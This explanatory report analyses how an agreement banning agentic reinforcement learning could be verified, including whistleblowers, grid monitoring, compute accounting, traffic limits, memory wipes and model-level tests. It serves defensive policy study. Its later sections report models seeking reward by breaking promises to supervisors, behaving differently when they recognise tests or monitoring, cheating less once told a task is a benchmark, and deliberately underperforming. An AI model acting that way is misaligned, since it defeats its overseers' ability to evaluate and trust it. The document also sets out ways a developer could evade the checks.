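A company that monitors its employees' computers and movements could identify a whistleblower or block their message. Baker and colleagues propose that the company regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit wouldn't reveal who had reported something. Employees could also check the company's declarations about their own work. An engineer who knows nothing about a hidden run may still notice that the company declared three times as many chips for a project as it really used.

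Interviewees can reveal a violation unintentionally, because people who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another about details. Intelligence agencies can search without the developer's permission, which is useful mainly for finding hidden sites.

An agreement could also place outside evaluators inside the company. An evaluator who sits with Dunmore's engineers and can read the system that assigns jobs to chips could ask why a project needed 100 chips last week and who has seen the results. This is an easy way to resolve many unexplained entries. But if Dunmore decides which teams and records the evaluator may see, the lack of a reported problem is little evidence about the rest.

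All of this evidence is weaker for small runs. Two or three engineers might be able to train a copy of W, and a loyal team of that size is much easier to assemble than a loyal staff of 500. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over more engineering work, which would leave fewer people who could report anything.

### Chips at hidden sites

A complete account of Dunmore's data center doesn't rule out undeclared training if Dunmore has chips elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Only a few companies make the chips, while a developer can split one training run across many small sites. But hundreds of thousands of advanced chips were already in circulation by 2023, as Shavit notes, and governments may be unable to locate some of them.

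Monitoring the electricity grid is another way to look for them. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined sites with as few as 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty lets people own without registering it. Including cooling, a 16-chip site draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Few businesses use power so steadily. Utilities have found smaller hidden loads. One in British Columbia used meters at several levels of its network to cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80%.

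A careful developer would put the chips behind the meter of a factory or another large customer. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States for a 16-chip site. Inspectors would then have to visit hosts at random.

| Hidden work, completed within two years | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections per year for a 95% chance of finding one |
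|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10^26 operations | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 operations | 13 | 24,112 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Large runs are easier to find because they need more sites, and discovering any one site exposes the operation.

Dunmore's smaller run needs only one site. Sixteen chips could finish it in about 11 months at 10% of peak speed, or in 81 days at the efficiency of pretraining. The chips have enough memory for W and an adapter. Finding one site among 235,000 by Parshall's method would take about 112,000 inspections a year for two years, which is longer than the run would last. Parshall also sets aside sites that generate their own power and assumes that the grid data are trustworthy, but a government that was hiding chips could falsify the data.

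Inspectors don't necessarily need a 95% chance of success. Parshall cites a standard result from inspection theory, that a rational developer is deterred if

chance of being caught > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If Dunmore would gain as much from a secret agent as it would lose from the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough. If it would gain nine times as much, the chance has to exceed 90%.

### What inspectors learned from uranium

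Nuclear inspectors also deal with both declared and undeclared activities. Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the state says it is, and complete if nothing is missing from the list.

For its first decades, the agency concentrated on correctness. Iraq's declared material had been in order, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that the country had been working secretly on nuclear weapons, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol. States that accept it provide more information and let inspectors into more places, including some with no declared material.

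The agency still makes this distinction in its annual conclusions. For states where it has enough evidence about both, it concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For many others, it says this only of declared material. Even the stronger conclusion rests on finding no indication of undeclared activities, which does not prove that none exist. A tool-only agreement could use the same two grades. Dunmore's transcripts might justify concluding that its declared training followed the rules. Concluding that all its training did would also require a complete account of its chips.

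The comparison works for chips, which are physical objects that factories make in known numbers, but not for weights. Removing uranium from a store leaves a shortfall that weighing can reveal, but copying W leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Unlike stolen uranium, a secretly trained agent can also be copied without limit, so one missed violation could supply any number of users.

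Another difference is that inspectors can measure the whole nuclear stock again when the accounts don't add up, but nobody can re-measure chip-hours that have already been used. If the taps or meters failed one month, the verifier has to rely on records that already exist.

### How precise the account has to be

Nuclear experts speak of breakout time, the time a state would need to produce a weapon, and use it to decide how often inspectors must visit. Harack and colleagues point out that a shorter breakout time calls for more frequent checks. The time t plays a similar role for Dunmore, and the formula can be turned around to give the largest unexplained share that keeps a hidden run from finishing too soon:

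u = F ÷ (Kt)

| Minimum time the run should take | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.43% (43 chips) | 4.3% (430 chips) |
| One year | 0.036% (under 4 chips) | 0.36% (36 chips) |
| Two years | 0.018% (under 2 chips) | 0.18% (18 chips) |

These figures again assume the efficiency of pretraining. At 10% of peak speed, Dunmore could have four times as many unexplained chips.

A temporary delay can still be useful. Parshall reasons that a very long run isn't worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. The longest run worth starting would take about two years under a strict treaty that slows progress, and four and a half months at today's pace. To make the smaller run take longer than even four and a half months, the verifier would need to account for all but about 0.1% of Dunmore's chip time. The tightest published bound from power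 measurements is 5.9%, about 60 times too loose.

The standard also depends on the size of the developer. If a company with a million chips leaves 1% of its computing time unexplained, that time is equivalent to 10,000 chips running full-time, as many as Dunmore has in total. The company could use it to complete the smaller run in about three hours. To give such a company the same breakout time as Dunmore, the verifier would have to make the unexplained share 100 times smaller.

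No accounting could be precise enough to enforce a rule that forbids every experiment, however small. If the threshold is 10^23 operations and unexplained chips must need at least a year to reach it, Dunmore could have about eight unexplained chips out of 10,000. Verifying that limit probably requires a record for every chip, from taps or built-in logs, and a physical check that idle chips are off. Power meters and interviews could then help the verifier find false records. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can verify rules on data center computation today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible.

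A ledger can account for every chip-hour and still be misleading if one entry is mislabeled. Dunmore's ledger includes 800,000 chip-hours for answering customers, more than six times what the smaller run would need at 10% of peak speed.

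## Distinguishing reinforcement learning from ordinary model use

Mislabeled chip-hours are a particular problem with reinforcement learning because generating rollouts and answering customers are the same operation, inference. They differ only in whether the request comes from a training task or a customer.

Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed 60 training steps of a 32-billion-parameter model. Rollouts took 49% of the time, or 58% when the answers were longer. The tasks copied the request and reply lengths of a commercial service, so those lengths would not distinguish the rollouts from customer traffic. Other papers report higher shares for rollouts. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that they can use 70% of computing resources when answers run to 16,000 tokens, and *BatchGen* (2026) gives a range of 60% to 80% of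 training time.

If rollouts take 70% of the computing, Dunmore's smaller hidden run of 125,000 chip-hours would use 87,500 for rollouts and 37,500 for everything else. The rollouts would make up only 11% of the 800,000 chip-hours that the ledger lists for customers. If the verifier can't tell rollouts from customer use, Dunmore can hide them there, and its 100 unexplained chips have to do only the remaining work, which takes 16 days instead of 52. Cankaya expects totals, such as the share of computing used for training, to show little about whether a developer follows specific rules, like running only approved models, and therefore wants evidence about each pass through a model.

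### One training cycle

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, describe what moves between the chips that generate rollouts and the chips that train: samples go one way and new weights go the other. For Dunmore, with 1,024 rollouts of 10,000 tokens per update, a cycle would look like this:

| Step | Data involved | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Inference chips receive tasks | A few megabytes of text | The same |
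| The model works on the tasks | 10 million tokens, including tool calls and results | The same |
| Training chips receive the rollouts and scores | About 40 megabytes | Similar to saving logs, except for the scores |
| Training chips compute an update | About 200 gigabytes of gradients | Absent |
| Inference chips receive new weights | 200 gigabytes, or 2 to 6 if only the changes are sent | Happens when a new version is released |

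The software does not help distinguish the first two steps from ordinary use. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, describes using the same serving program for customers, evaluations and rollouts. In training, the models use the same tools as in the product. The developers assigned two to three times as many chips to inference as to training.

The steps can also take place far apart. Cursor had another company, Fireworks AI, run the rollouts for Composer 2 on clusters in the United States and Europe. None of these clusters needed a direct connection to the training cluster. An inspector at one of those sites would have found only inference and regular deliveries of weights.

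Timing can sometimes reveal reinforcement learning. In the simplest systems, no update can start until every rollout has finished, so a few long ones delay it. *BatchGen* found that the last few rollouts took 30% to 80% of the generation time and left most of the chips' capacity idle. A service answering customers' requests wouldn't normally show this repeated slowdown and restart. But many developers, including Cursor and the Laguna team, generate and train at the same time to avoid the idle time, so a steady flow of requests doesn't rule out reinforcement learning.

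The last step, sending the updated weights to the inference chips, can require little data. Training chips keep a precise copy of the weights, in which nearly every number changes at each update. Inference chips usually hold a rounded copy, and most of the changes are too small to alter the rounded numbers. In agentic training of a 30-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues found that only 0.7% of the rounded numbers changed per update. Sending only those numbers reduced the transfer by a factor of 32 to 54, or 60 to 101 with compression. Cursor reports that the changes totaled a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights.

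### Compartmentalized work

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes a property that inference has and large training runs lack. The developer first commits to a frozen set of weights and inference software. Its work is compartmentalized if all the traffic in and out of the data center divides into pairs of an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ such that

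size(xᵢ) ≤ a, size(yᵢ) ≤ b, cost(xᵢ → yᵢ) ≤ c

Here a and b limit the data, and c limits the computation needed to reproduce yᵢ exactly from the frozen files and xᵢ. A customer's request and the reply can serve as xᵢ and yᵢ, because the reply doesn't depend on what other customers asked. In training, however, each result depends on all the data that came before it.

The sizes are very different. At four bytes of text per token and 16 bytes of training state per weight, the figures for Dunmore's model are roughly as follows:

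| Work to reproduce | Data needed besides the frozen files | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| A reply to a million-token request | 4 megabytes | 2×10^17 |
| One training update on 10 million tokens | 1.6 terabytes | 6×10^18 |
| The whole pretraining run | 60 terabytes | 9×10^24 |

The pretraining run uses more than ten million times as much data and computation as the request. Even a run on one trillion tokens would need a million times as much data as the request. Dividing the run into single updates doesn't make it compartmentalized, because each update needs the current training state, which is 400,000 times as large as the request. The paper argues that a data center couldn't pass the test during a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed to pass it.

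In reinforcement learning, each rollout is a request and a reply, so it passes. The update fails for the same reason as any other training update. Rollouts from the updated model also fail, because nobody can reproduce them from the old frozen weights without the weight changes. But those changes total 2 to 6 gigabytes, about 500 to 1,500 times the size of the request. That margin is much narrower than for pretraining, and the paper's argument concerns frontier training runs.

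The method also protects the developer's secrets, so a pass shows the verifier only that the data center served some frozen model. The verifier needs binding as well to learn that the model was W.

### Limits on traffic

A verifier could also slow training down rather than try to recognize it. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data center into pods, each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. In the main example, a pod has 72 GPUs and 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. A device on the pod's outside connection limits traffic to 125 megabytes per second in each direction, and a router sends every request to a randomly chosen pod.

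This is plenty for text, since a fully occupied pod would receive 5 or 6 megabytes per second. Training a model with 60 trillion weights, about ten times the size of the current frontier, is another matter. The training state would take at least 480 terabytes, so the developer would have to split the model among many pods and pass intermediate results between them for every token. Lucid Computing estimates the slowdown as

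I ≥ τ₀ × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × β)

where

- τ₀ is the normal training speed of a pod (12,000 tokens per second);
- S is the number of parts the model is split into;
- b is the data per token that passes from one part to the next (about 32 kilobytes);
- f is the chance that the router picks a pod with the right part;
- β is the traffic limit.

If the pods also use their slower memory, 16 parts are enough and f is 1/16, which makes training about 1,500 times slower. Compressing the intermediate results to a quarter of their size reduces the slowdown to about 370 times. Lucid Computing derives its conservative minimum of about 350 from this figure.

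These are a company's estimates for a design that nobody has built or attacked. An AI research tool produced the calculations, and the company is still working on a proof of concept. The minimum would fall to about 140 if two unproven techniques worked. It also assumes that an auditor controls which pods each router serves.

Lucid Computing explicitly excludes models that fit in one pod, as well as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside a pod, and leaves those cases to a later system based on re-execution. W is excluded because its training state would take up only about an eighth of a pod's fast memory. At a tenth of peak speed, one pod could complete Dunmore's smaller run in about a week, so the run wouldn't need to be spread over many pods, which the design would make hard.

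### Memory wipes

Training leaves traces in memory, such as updated weights, the optimizer's running averages and stored rollouts. In a memory wipe, the developer overwrites everything stored on a machine and proves it has done so to the verifier, who then allows only approved files back onto the machine.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports first tests of such a proof. The verifier sends a starting number, from which the machine computes enough values to fill its memory. Each value is a hash of earlier ones:

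L(n) = H(n ∘ L(p₁) ∘ … ∘ L(pₖ))

Here L(n) is the value for position n, H is a hash function, and p₁ to pₖ are the positions it depends on. The verifier then asks for values at random positions and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A machine that had kept other data in its memory would have to recompute the missing values. Each would take at least 65,536 hashes, but the test machine's processor could compute only 40,900 in the time allowed.

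The program erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and all of an attached disk. Amodo Design then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and scaled them up to the newer GB200 system. Without disks, wiping one GB200 tray would take about 43 minutes. Filling one terabyte of disk took about an hour and 35 minutes, so a system with 15 terabytes could need more than 24 hours. The company has not yet wiped a GB200 and is considering ways to keep disks outside the trays.

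Some memory must stay unwiped because it holds the wiping program. Amodo Design thinks it can keep this part below one gibibyte, a little over a billion bytes. One gibibyte is negligible compared with 1.6 terabytes of training state, but it is more than three times the size of Dunmore's adapter.

Wipes interrupt a long run only if its results can't leave the machine beforehand, so they have to be combined with control over traffic. The frequency of wipes also matters more for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. *SortedRL* reports that the rollout stage of one step takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, so dozens of steps could fit between daily wipes.

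### How often the weights change

Compartmentalization and traffic limits work best when training has to move or store very large amounts of data, as large pretraining runs do. The same is true of the interconnect limits in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The paper uses pretraining as a proxy for risk and says that agreements may later have to focus on inference or post-training. Cankaya's design can capture smaller workloads, but Cankaya leaves open how much covert reinforcement learning would matter.

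Reinforcement learning is hardest to distinguish from ordinary model use when customers supply the rollouts. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains a coding agent on its users' work. Cursor serves a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. It can release a new version every five hours. Because the rollouts are customer traffic, even a perfect test for separating the two would detect nothing, though the new weights would still be visible.

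For a tool-only agreement, the best evidence is therefore how often new weights arrive on the inference chips and whether each set has a verified origin. Dunmore's smaller run has 5.6 million rollouts, or about 5,500 updates at 1,024 rollouts each. On 100 chips, it would take 52 days, with one update every 14 minutes. Cursor sent new weights to its inference chips after every update to Composer 2, and the Laguna developers did so after every second update. A company that serves a finished model might go weeks without changing the weights. But useful agents don't always need thousands of updates. The Glasseek search agent, for example, needed only 100.

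A verifier wouldn't have to examine all the weights to notice a change. A model's weights are stored in many separate tables. Hu and colleagues found that each update changed few of the rounded numbers, but the changes were spread over about 95% of the tables. Comparing hashes of one randomly chosen table before and after a single update would therefore reveal the update about 95% of the time. This makes the partial snapshots in Shavit's scheme more useful than they might seem. The measurement comes from training that updated all the weights, so it doesn't apply to an adapter stored separately.

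A developer doing only permitted pretraining could also load new weights onto its inference system at a high rate, so a high rate isn't proof of a violation. The Laguna developers, for example, automatically test checkpoints during every training experiment and load each one onto the same inference system that serves customers.

A low rate of weight updates doesn't prove compliance, since Dunmore could load a finished agent just once. The verifier has to know where each set of weights came from. Before loading a set, Dunmore could register a commitment to it and a transcript linking it to weights already on the approved list. Re-execution would test the transcript, and lineage checks would cover the data. A frequently updated model could then comply, while a model that appeared once without a history would not.

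### Would a limit on weight changes be enough?

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that countries would declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily pause all new training, "probably via something like inference-only verification". The verifier would check that the chips only ran existing models.

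During such a pause, the list of approved weights can stay closed. If the verifier finds unlisted weights on a declared chip, it doesn't need to determine what kind of training produced them. A tool-only agreement is harder to enforce this way because Dunmore may continue to pretrain and fine-tune, so its list must accept new entries. The parties could still limit how often the list changes.

That would obstruct reinforcement learning, which works best when the current model generates the rollouts. Jackson and colleagues explain that using data from older versions makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. The Laguna developers use no rollout more than ten updates old. If Dunmore followed the same rule, it would need to load new weights at least once every ten updates.

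| | Run of 100 updates | Run of 5,500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Loads needed | 10 | 550 |
| Duration at one load a month | 10 months | 46 years |
| Duration at one load every five hours | 2 days | 115 days |

A monthly limit would thus make the long run unworkable and considerably delay the short one, whereas a limit loose enough to allow Cursor's schedule would barely slow the short run. But the ten-update rule is one company's compromise between speed and stability. A developer might accept worse results from training on older rollouts, and no published experiment shows how much worse they would be at a monthly pace.

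A limit also works only if the verifier can identify the weights in use. The verifier could repeat computations on its own hardware, but Dunmore would then have to trust that hardware with its secrets. If Dunmore supplies the hardware, its secrets are safer, but the verifier learns less about which model ran. Compartmentalization fits the second arrangement, so it can't enforce a list by itself.

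The limit also doesn't restrict how an approved model's output is used. Cursor's system shows that ordinary use can produce vast amounts of training data while the weights stay fixed. The next approved model might have been trained on that data, so the verifier would need to check the new model's training data as well as count the model as one permitted change. The limit also applies only to chips the verifier knows about. Since updates can take less than half of a run's chip time, the verifier would have to account for all other chips more tightly than the size of the whole run suggests.

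A limit on changes is a useful addition to checks on origin, mainly because it leaves the verifier fewer new models to trace.

### Costs for legitimate users

Companies have good reasons to change a model often, such as correcting errors or closing a security hole. A tool-only agreement would forbid Cursor's five-hour cycle because it uses agentic reinforcement learning, but a company might want to release permitted fine-tuning at the same pace, about 34 versions a week. If repeating each update took 7.5 minutes on the full cluster, the same as Dunmore's fine-tuning on 3 billion tokens, repeating all of them in full would use 2.5% of the cluster's time. That share is tolerable, but waiting for approval might not be, especially when the old version has a dangerous fault. An agreement could let urgent changes run provisionally while the verifier checks them.

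Traffic limits would be hardest on agents. Lucid Computing says the requirement that a pod do only inference is the most burdensome part of its design for developers. Browsers, code execution and other tools would have to run outside the pod, and after each tool call the router might send the agent's next request to a different pod. The agent would then have to send its whole history again. If an agent takes 100 steps and gradually builds up a history of 10,000 tokens, the pods would process about 500,000 tokens of input, about 50 times as many as if one pod had kept the session in memory. Lucid Computing says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

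Images also use much more of the allowed traffic than text. Text needs about four bytes per token, while Lucid Computing estimates 50 to 150 for images. A pod that mostly handles images could receive 30 to 60 megabytes per second, up to half the proposed limit. These estimates exclude video, and an agent that continuously watches a screen could need far more. Raising the limit tenfold would accommodate more of this work, but it would cut the estimated slowdown for large training runs from a factor of 350 to 35.

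Wipes take machines out of service. A tray without disks would lose 3% of its working time if it were wiped for 43 minutes a day. If disks made the wipe take 24 hours, even a weekly wipe would take up 14% of the tray's working time.

Companies that let customers fine-tune their own versions would also need an entry on the approved list for each customer's adapter, which could mean thousands of entries. Lucid Computing expects its design to accommodate many uses of adapters easily, but the design doesn't check where the adapters came from. The service could perform the fine-tuning itself and register each transcript automatically. Customers who trained an adapter elsewhere would have to supply its history, which many may not have kept.

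## Looking for signs of reinforcement learning in the model itself

Customers who trained an adapter elsewhere may have kept no records, and a developer that broke the agreement would hand over false ones. In either case, the verifier could look for traces of forbidden training in the model's weights or behavior.

### Comparing two checkpoints

The simplest test of the weights counts how many of them changed between two checkpoints:

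share unchanged = 1 − (number of weights that differ) ÷ (number of weights)

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) calculated this share in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* for public models whose developers had released checkpoints from before and after a stage of training. The models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The researchers counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

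Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. Even after about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were the same as its base model's. The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, so they wouldn't show up as a few altered layers.

Mukherjee and colleagues count preference methods such as direct preference optimization as reinforcement learning. To find the cause of the pattern, they compared training on less familiar text with training on text that the model was already likely to write.

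| Training | Familiar text | Less familiar text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.4% and 91.2% unchanged | 6.8% unchanged |
| Direct preference optimization | 81.4% unchanged | 6.8% and 7.7% unchanged |

How familiar the text was to the model mattered far more than the training method. Reinforcement learning usually trains on familiar text because the model writes its own rollouts. Two techniques that developers use to keep updates small had little effect.

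### The effect of rounding

Rounding can also hide small weight changes. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight can drift by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. If each update moves the weight by 0.000001, that takes about 60 updates in the same direction, or about six at ten times the learning rate. Developers often use a lower learning rate for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning, which would produce the same contrast even if the text made no difference.

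This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that each update changes nearly all of the precise weights but only 0.7% of the rounded ones. Mukherjee and colleagues describe about 72% of the weights in one run as never updated, but many of those may have changed by amounts too small to store.

Both explanations can be true, since familiar text probably leads to smaller updates and rounding then hides them. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test the effect of the learning rate, and they acknowledge that the public checkpoints differ in several ways at once. Neither explanation depends on the reward, so the pattern is evidence of small updates rather than of reinforcement learning specifically.

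### What a verifier could do with the pattern

Supervised training can therefore leave the same pattern. The 91.2% figure comes from fine-tuning a model on its own selected answers, which a strict agreement might forbid anyway as the simplest form of reinforcement learning. But permitted preference training can leave the pattern too, and so might gentle supervised training. The comparison also doesn't distinguish agentic from single-step training.

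A developer can easily remove the pattern. Suppose Dunmore's reinforcement learning leaves 80% of the weights unchanged, and a later round of supervised fine-tuning leaves 10% unchanged. If the two affect weights independently, 8% stay the same through both, which is within the normal range for supervised fine-tuning alone. The result is the same if the fine-tuning comes first. Dunmore could also nudge most of the weights to the next value bfloat16 can store, which takes almost no computing power.

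The verifier needs the earlier checkpoint to make this comparison. If Dunmore supplies its pretrained model but withholds the checkpoint between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the verifier again sees only the combined 8%. A public base model would solve this problem, because the verifier can download its own copy. The method would also help if an inspector found unlisted weights on one of Dunmore's chips. If 80% of them matched W exactly, they would almost certainly be a copy of W after further training, and the inspector would have good reason to suspect reinforcement learning.

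Which weights changed may be more informative than how many. Mukherjee and colleagues ran the same training twice with different random seeds, and each run changed about 60% of the weights that the other changed, compared with 37% expected by chance. The overlap was also well above chance when the data, seed and algorithm all differed. A verifier could run its own reinforcement learning on Dunmore's pretrained model and look for a similar overlap with W. But the researchers compared only runs they classed as reinforcement learning, so the verifier would first have to measure how much the weights changed by supervised training overlap with those changed by reinforcement learning.

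### Identifying a model by its choice of tools

Training a model to use tools also gives it habits that an outsider can observe. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, use these habits to test for substituted models. The researchers, from the German security institute CISPA, give a model an ordinary request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would do the job equally well. They repeat each of 20 such situations 50 times, with the tools in random order, and calculate

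T = Σₖ ‖φₖ(reference) − φₖ(service)‖²

where φₖ lists the share of all 1,000 choices that went to each tool in situation k. To see how large T can get by chance, they shuffle the results between the two models 1,000 times. T raises an alarm if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled values.

The test told apart all 630 pairs among 36 open models and raised no false alarms when comparing each model with itself. When a system prompt was added without changing the weights, the test raised one false alarm in 15 trials, compared with ten and eight for two tests based on the model's text. A full test costs less than a dollar.

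This test could show a verifier that Dunmore serves a different model from W, but not how Dunmore trained it. Further training sometimes changes a model's tool habits greatly. In these habits, a reasoning version of Qwen3 was about 14 times as far from four other Qwen3 models as those four were from one another. But three models that shared a fine-tuning recipe each stayed closer to their own base model than to the other two.

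The test doesn't need the service operator's cooperation, but it does need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. For a private model like W, only Dunmore can supply one. Dunmore could also split requests between different models. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini passed as GPT-4o once the real GPT-4o answered half the requests.

### Planting markers in the training data

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, test whether a company used certain material in reinforcement learning. Many AI companies promise not to train on their customers' documents. An auditor posing as a customer uploads documents that contain a rare marker, asks questions about them, and gives better ratings to answers that contain something odd, such as a particular string of capital letters. If the company trains on these documents and ratings, the model should become slightly more likely to write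 the string when it sees the marker. The auditor measures

s = average of [log p(string | document with marker) − log p(string | same document without marker)]

For each of two datasets, the researchers trained 100 small models, half with the documents and half without. They set the cutoff so that the test wrongly flagged at most 10% of compliant models. At that cutoff, the test caught 67% of the violators on one dataset and 60% on the other. The auditor needs a service that reveals token probabilities, but no other cooperation from the developer.

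All 200 models went through reinforcement learning, so the test can show what material a company used but not whether it used reinforcement learning. A verifier could perhaps adapt it to check whether Dunmore trains on its customers' work, as Cursor does. But if Dunmore trains an agent on private tasks, no marker enters the data. In the test, markers made up 1% of the training examples, and the signal disappeared below 0.1%. For Dunmore's smaller hidden run, 1% would be 56,000 planted conversations, all of which would have to get through the company's filtering.

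### Looking for reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when its developer wants something else. This behavior is closer to what worries supporters of tool-only agreements.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tune two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The more the copies' behavior follows the grader's preferences, the more reward-seeking the model is.

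They applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then break the promise to finish the work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
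| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style at four stages of the run, using 36 fine-tuned versions of each checkpoint. The tendency to follow the grader grew in these tests too, on average across 14 evaluations, though the evidence was mixed on some of them.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but it isn't a test for whether a model had such training. Both checkpoints in the table had been through some reinforcement learning, and the study gives no detection or false-alarm rate for telling them apart from models that had none. Supervised training can also make a model reward-seeking. After the researchers fine-tuned the open model gpt-oss-120b on examples of pleasing a grader, it showed an 81-point gap in one comparison between a grader and users.

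A fixed cutoff would also miss some models. A version of Kimi K2.5 trained with reinforcement learning that encouraged cheating showed a gap of only 15 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b. The method requires more cooperation than the others, since OpenAI had to provide internal checkpoints and let researchers retrain them.

### What a clean result is worth

No one has measured how often any of these tests would detect secret agentic reinforcement learning. Suppose a test matched the better of the two results for planted markers, a 67% detection rate with a 10% false alarm rate. Suppose also that 200 of 1,000 developers like Dunmore have cheated.

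| | Cheated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 134 | 80 | 214 |
| Clean result | 66 | 720 | 786 |

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a developer with a clean result cheated:

P(cheated | clean) = P(clean | cheated) × P(cheated) ÷ P(clean)

= 0.33 × 0.2 ÷ 0.786 ≈ 0.084

A clean result therefore lowers the verifier's suspicion from 20% to 8.4%. An alarm raises it to 63%.

Lowering the false-alarm rate hardly makes a clean result stronger evidence of no cheating. Chen and colleagues found that detection stayed about the same when they lowered the rate from 10% to 1%. At 1%, an alarm would mean a 94% chance of cheating, but a clean result would still leave a 7.7% chance, because the test misses a third of the cheaters at either rate.

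Three clean results would reduce the chance of missing a violation to about 1.2% only if the tests were independent, and they probably aren't. Chen and colleagues found that some violating models gave a strong signal while others were indistinguishable from compliant ones, so a model that passes once is likely to pass again.

The calculation also assumes that cheaters don't prepare for the test. If they did, and the detection rate fell to 10%, the test would flag cheaters and honest developers equally often. A clean result would then leave the verifier's suspicion unchanged at 20%.

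### Models that recognize tests

Detection rates can fall even if the developer does nothing, because models increasingly recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

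Recognizing a test matters only if the model then acts differently. When the AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for barely estimating how much the model's behavior changes as a result, or in which direction.

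A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they could complete by cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative. If those rates held, a verifier who watched ten attempts would have a 98% chance of seeing Fable 5.2 cheat at least once without the added line, and a 52% chance with it.

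Højmark and colleagues saw similar behavior when they stated a grader's preference in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code users wanted. This is one reason they instill beliefs through fine-tuning instead.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it has recognized a test. In AISI tests reported by 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing anything down. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Comparing checkpoints avoids this problem because it doesn't require running the model.

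### Limiting ability instead of training

An agreement could instead limit what models can do, however they learned it. For example, it might forbid any model that completes more than 20% of Terminal-Bench, the set of terminal tasks used to test the agent-trained students. The best of those students scored 24.3% after purely supervised training, so the limit would cover it, while a training rule that exempts imitation would not. The limit would also cover merged weights and, if the verifier tests the complete product, adapters and scaffolding. The verifier wouldn't need a lineage or a trustworthy log, and a weak model that had a little harmless reinforcement learning would pass.

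Companies already set ability thresholds for themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes one for automating AI research. It also warns that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

Those warnings matter more when a developer wants a low score. The law firm CMS reported in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026) that AISI had found models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted, but had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. The lack of evidence for spontaneous underperformance is little reassurance here, because Dunmore writes the prompts and could tell the model to underperform. A verifier with access to the weights could try to bring out hidden ability by fine-tuning a copy on similar tasks, but Dunmore would have to allow it.

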